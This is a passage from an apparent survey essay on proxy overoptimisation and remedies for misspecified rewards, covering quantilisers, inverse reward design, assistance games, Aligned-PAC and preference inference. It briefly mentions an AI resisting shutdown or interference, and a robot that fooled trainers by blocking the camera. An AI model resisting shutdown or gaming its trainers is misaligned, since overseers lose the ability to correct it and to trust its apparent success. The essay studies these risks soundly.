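Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the value of n at which average true reward peaks. It ranks the answers by proxy score, calculates how the average true reward changes with n, and looks for the point where the change is zero. It can also tune a softer rule that picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

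In one experiment, researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. With about fifty or more candidates, the tuned soft rule earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They could again tune the rule to avoid the fall in true reward, and where the proxy always pointed the wrong way, the best setting was to ignore it.

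HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores. The researchers suggest getting them once from a more expensive judge. This is practical for a chatbot, but HedgeTune then finds where the judge's score peaks, so it doesn't correct any error the judge shares with the proxy.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a stopping point by marking down answers about which there is little evidence, a form of pessimism borrowed from reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as the number of candidates grew, while the pessimistic version kept improving. The penalty must be mild enough that good but unusual answers can still be chosen.

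### Aiming for enough

All these methods still treat a higher proxy score as better. An *aspiration-based* agent instead aims for a target level. If the target is 100 paperclips, a plan that makes a million is no better than one that makes 100, so the agent has no reason to take over a steel industry.

An agent that wants to be as certain as possible of having 100 paperclips is still maximising a probability, so it might recount them forever or stop people from interfering with its work. A designer can avoid this by setting the target as an expected number of 100 instead. If one plan would make 80 on average and another 120, the agent can meet that target by tossing a coin between them, and it gains nothing from further certainty.

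An agent with a target for the proxy has no reason to destroy what the proxy omits once it can meet the target, but it has no reason to protect it either. In the example of happiness and beauty, people start with 3 of each, and true utility is the sum. A happiness target of 3.58 is compatible with any level of beauty from 0 to 3. If the agent picks a level at random, true utility averages about 5.1, less than the 6 people would have if the agent did nothing.

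If the agent also had to change as little else as possible, beauty would stay at 3 and true utility would rise to 6.58. But the agent would then need a measure of change, which can also leave things out.

MIRI raises another difficulty with agents that only have to reach a threshold, which is that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to reach it. A quantiliser is less likely to build a maximiser if doing so is very unusual under its base distribution.

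### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a remedy he calls "chill optimisation", in which people build the best proxy they can, optimise it until true utility starts to fall, then stop and try to build a better one. They only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse, without measuring true utility or knowing the angle between two rewards.

This may not reach the best outcome, or even improve on the present, since things could get worse from the first step. Neth thinks it is plausible for public policy, where a government can drop a harmful target, though law or institutional habit may keep it in place.

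Neth has several doubts about stopping the optimisation when true utility starts to fall. People may not be able to tell that it is falling if it depends on things they can't measure. The effects may also arrive late, as they did for Wiener's factory owner. Even a visible decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster, while the optimisation is helping. An AI might also prevent people from switching it off. Neth still considers that problem more tractable than finding the best proxy for every situation.

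Limiting optimisation also depends on true performance declining gradually as the proxy is optimised harder, which it didn't for the traffic agents. A sudden failure would be harder to reverse in the financial system than in a traffic simulation.

### What restraint costs

The obvious objection to all these remedies is that competitors may not use them. *Explained simply quantilizers* accepts that quantilisers give up some capability in exchange for safety. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean of the base distribution, while the best of a million candidates averages 4.9. A trading firm may not want to use a quantiliser if its rivals pick the best of a million candidates.

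One reply is that a company loses nothing by holding back once further optimisation has stopped helping. In the example where the top answers are worthless, a company that considers four drafts has a much better product than one that considers fifty, and it spends less on computing. This reply is good when customers can recognise quality, but they often rely on test scores and first impressions. Those are proxies too, so a company that optimises too far may look better for quite a while.

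Another reply is that a better base distribution recovers some of the lost performance. The top 1% of actions an expert might take are often good enough, and they improve if the expert does. But a competitor can start from the same expert and select more strongly, so restraint loses less performance but still gives no competitive advantage.

The objection is most serious when the harm falls on other people. A firm whose AI takes a 1 in 100 risk of crashing the market keeps all its profits in the 99 cases without a crash and bears only part of the loss when one happens. A more cautious firm gives up some of those profits and still suffers if another firm causes a crash. Each firm might prefer that all of them were cautious, but it has little reason to go first unless the law or an enforceable agreement binds the others.

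## Remedies that replace the single fixed reward, 2016 to 2026

A quantiliser optimises a flawed proxy less aggressively but does not fix it. Developers can also change the signal, for example by having a machine treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants rather than as the definition of it.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward makes it hurry and keep off the grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that takes her reward literally may then drive into lava when it encounters some.

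The researchers' robot assumes only that Alice picked a reward that works well in the training environment. If her true reward is w\*, the chance that she writes the proxy w̃ is proportional to

e^(βV),

where V is the average true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β is larger the better she is at designing rewards. Without lava in training, V is the same whether Alice hates lava, loves it or doesn't mind it. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should stay unsure.

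Suppose the robot can take a short route of six steps, two of them over lava, or a long route of ten steps over dirt. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for the extra reward on a lava square.

| Extra value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| +10 | +14 | −10 |

A robot that maximises expected reward still drives over the lava, because the short route has the higher average reward, −6. Averaging several possible rewards produces a single reward, and maximising it ignores the uncertainty about which one is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot compare the worst case for each route instead, and it takes the long route because its worst case is −10, compared with −26 for the short one. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold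 if it had never encountered gold before.

Asking works better than either, since the robot averages about −0.7 if Alice tells it which row is right before it sets off. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues proposed a framework that encourages asking, called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine are both scored by the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and to let the person stop it, since both give it information about the reward.

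A weakness of worst-case planning is that its choice of route depends on the zero point of each candidate reward. If we add 100 to both routes in the middle row, the long route still scores 16 points more in that row. But the worst case for the short route is now −6, against −10 for the long one, so the robot drives over the lava. The designer therefore has to choose each zero point. The researchers got their best results by setting zero at the average mix of terrain in training, and they think this worked because the test maps were similar.

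In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot reliably avoided it when a separate input identified each kind of terrain, and did nearly as well with only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Every method did much worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, so it could mistake lava for a target.

The approach also fails if the robot's list of candidates leaves out the true value. Suppose it considers only −1, 0 and +1 for a lava square. The short route then scores −8, −6 or −4, so it beats the long route in all three cases. The robot therefore drives over the lava without asking first, and will interpret a shout of "stop" as Alice's mistake. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

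Such a gap can be hard to spot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are linear in the robot's inputs, and warn that these would probably fail if the inputs were colours. If lava's colour were exactly halfway between the colours of dirt and the target, every linear reward would have to score lava halfway between dirt and the target.

### How accurate a model of people has to be

A machine that learns from what people do needs a model of how their behaviour depends on what they want. The usual model is that people choose better actions more often and make random mistakes. But many mistakes are systematic, such as putting off unpleasant tasks. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Any model developers can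 build will therefore be partly wrong.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of human behaviour leads to errors in the inferred reward about as large as any model could cause. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any record of behaviour, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation. Yet the squared error in the inferred parameters of this person's reward is more than half the maximum possible within the set of candidate rewards, so it is unbounded if that set is unbounded.

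The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record. If the record contains a turn of 12.3 degrees, the chance of turning by precisely 12.3 degrees can depend on the person's reward quite differently from the chance of turning by 12.2 or 12.4. A change this narrow hardly affects the KL divergence between the person and the model, but the machine learns only from the recorded actions. This is the same kind of thin spike as before, but in the model of the person instead of the proxy. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see why anybody's habits would differ at exactly the actions that were recorded.

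They also prove a reassuring result for people whose behaviour depends on their reward in a more orderly way:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The divergence is an average over the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply the recorded actions distinguish one reward from another. With c at 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, or a distance of about 0.2 between the learned and true parameters. Developers have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve that distance, because the bound is on the squared error.

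The bound depends on a condition called log-concavity, which roughly means that once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more of the same change never makes it attractive again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make you choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. But in simulated tasks with human-like biases, and with a bias they derived from real people's behaviour, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. As with the Lipschitz constant, the bound is of little use without a value for c. If c is 0.001, the 0.04 in the example becomes 20.

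A small error in the parameters can also do a lot of harm. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify tiny differences between the learned reward and the true one, so they could bound the error but not the harm it causes.

### Revising the proxy

People can also correct a proxy as its omissions begin to matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved the theorem about omitted features, worked out conditions under which this succeeds. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In their website example, utility is the sum of the scores and resource use is the sum of their squares, so a feature with a score of s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start at 2, which gives them a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being start at 6, which gives them about 0.08.

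Their rule is to build each new proxy from the most and least sensitive features, while the machine holds everything else constant. Suppose the first proxy uses revenue and diversity. The machine does best by moving both to 5.48, which raises true utility from 16 to about 19. People then switch the proxy to engagement and well-being. The machine moves both to 4.47, which raises true utility to 19.9. The maximum is 20, and the fixed proxy ended at 14.1.

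Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best state if utility is concave and the set of feasible states has a suitable shape. They also consider a machine that changes omitted features but wastes no resources. For this machine, a proxy made of the most sensitive features guarantees an improvement near the present state, as long as people revise the proxy often enough relative to how fast the machine changes the world. If the machine may waste resources, it could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

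Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements the rule requires. In the example, the second proxy needs a score for community well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure. Calculating any sensitivity also requires knowing true utility, and a machine can hardly hold something constant if nobody can measure it.

Given this objection, the rule can't serve as an exact procedure. The advice behind it is less affected, because noticing what has become scarce is easier than measuring everything. A website's staff might know that well-being had become their worst problem long before they could measure it. They would still need to give the machine some number to increase, and that number would be another proxy. Neth accepts that changing proxies can sometimes avoid failure, and he thinks using several at once can also help, although they may all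 omit the same thing.

### Many requirements with thresholds

Using several proxies raises the question of how many are enough. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposed a framework for answering it, called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new examples. Aligned-PAC extends this to requirements, addressing when success on a sample of them carries over to new ones.

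A requirement consists of a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a system does, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ, the largest average loss that people will accept. Requirements come from a wider distribution T. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

P(average loss of h on D > τ),

the probability that h fails a requirement drawn at random from T.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so the car does too. Imitation also gives very little weight to rare dangers. Suppose the human driver steers round a hazard in one moment out of 100,000. Model A gives that manoeuvre a probability of 50%, and model B gives it 99%. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the driver did. The hazard raises A's average loss by only 0.000007 relative to B's. If A's average loss on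 ordinary driving is 0.01 lower, A appears to be a much better model, even though it might hit half the obstacles.

Aligned-PAC would set separate requirements for ordinary driving and for hazards, and would test the hazard requirements only on hazards. Once a car imitates ordinary driving well enough, further improvement there earns no credit and can't make up for hitting things. Yudkowsky thinks some values combine in a similar way, so that if one is missing entirely, no amount of the others can make up for it.

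To check a finished system, developers draw requirements that were not used in training. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance of accepting a system that seriously fails more than 1% of all requirements. They must then draw 600 requirements, and the system must pass all of them. The number comes from ⌈2 ln(1/δ)/ε⌉, where δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. If a serious failure means exceeding the threshold by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, each requirement needs 35 test situations.

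Measuring the gap between performance on the training requirements and on T takes many more fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which each loss exceeds its threshold, then compare the averages. The number of fresh requirements needed grows in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is now the permitted error in the gap. With 95% confidence, their simplest method needs about 3,500 requirements to estimate the gap to within 0.1 and 350,000 to estimate it to within 0.01. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

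Like other tests of average closeness, these tests allow a few failures, which may be the ones that matter. If T gives the requirement "don't kill anyone" a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 55% chance that 600 random draws never include it. Designers can give it more weight, but only if they think of it. The guarantees also apply only to a system that developers finalized before the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements to check the improved version.

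The framework also includes a training method. Developers train a series of models, each time putting more weight on the requirements the last model did badly on. For each use, they pick one of these models at random. The mixture meets every training requirement on average if a single model could meet them all with room to spare and training always finds something close to the best model. For 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a spare margin of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives about 24,000 rounds of training. Fewer might be enough, but the method is far from practical for large models.

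Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the central question of their framework, which is how many training requirements make success on unseen ones likely. They also don't know how to choose T so that it represents what people want. A designer who forgets lava when writing a reward can also forget it when writing a thousand requirements. An AI could write the requirements instead, but it might have the same blind spots as the system it is testing.

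### If no reward is the true one

All these methods assume that people have a true reward, or at least a set of requirements that represents what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could work out someone's reward if it knew what that person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes every bias and weakness. Suppose a woman says she wants to give up smoking, then lights a cigarette. She may want to stop but lack the willpower, or she may want to smoke and have said otherwise to please her doctor. Both explanations fit her behavior, but each pairs a different reward with a different planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward, there is a planner such that the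 two together fit everything the person does.

Some of the explanations that fit are absurd. She might want nothing and just behave this way. She might want exactly what she does at every moment and be perfectly rational. Or she might want the opposite and always choose the worst available action. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule these out, because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour and so are among the simplest. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version, with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, that is hardly any longer.

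Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include the details of human irrationality, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Assuming the true reward is smooth wouldn't help either, since a reward and its negative have the same Lipschitz constant.

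More observation can't solve the problem, because the theorem holds even if the machine knows a person's behaviour perfectly. The machine also needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Language models may have learned them from text in which people call one another weak-willed or confused. Writing is behaviour too, so a developer still has to assume that people mostly mean what they write, but that assumption is much shorter than a list of everything people value.

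Charlie Steiner goes further in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a series about machines that learn human values, arguing that even the exact state of a person's brain leaves room for several acceptable accounts of what that person wants, and that none of them has to be the true one. Steiner sees preferences as part of how we model people, and thinks a machine should learn how they would want to be modelled.

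Even if there is no single fact about what the smoker wants, a machine can still fail her. On every acceptable account of her, she doesn't want to burn to death, and the accounts differ mainly in unusual cases. Steiner's view is also no defense of simple reward signals, because a proxy that fails when there is a true reward to aim for is unlikely to do better when there are several accounts to satisfy.

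"Error" now means disagreement between acceptable accounts of human preferences. Suppose three accounts score a familiar future at 0.80, 0.82 and 0.79, and a bizarre one at 1.00, 0.10 and 0.45. A machine that maximised the first account would choose the bizarre future, which is terrible by the second. Steiner thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down where the accounts diverge, and doesn't expect an undiscovered ideal future there. In Steiner's view, a machine should be reluctant to take the world that far.

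The 2ε bound still holds between any two accounts that never differ by more than ε. Smoothness becomes a property of each account, in whatever coordinates that account uses. If two accounts agree about a familiar situation and both have a Lipschitz constant of L in the same coordinates, they can differ by at most 2Ld at a distance d from it. If L is small, disagreement can grow only gradually, so a machine that monitored it would get some warning. This doesn't help if the machine can reach a distant state in a single step, or if the accounts share a mistake.

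Steiner judges existing methods by whether they respect a wide range of values, let people influence how a machine models them, and avoid pushing the world into unfamiliar states. Mild optimisation helps mainly with the last. Human supervision covers a wide range of values, but only while people understand what the machine is doing. In one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball were fooled when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera. Steiner does not solve how a machine would find people within its own model of the world, or how it could compare preferences across two models that use different concepts.
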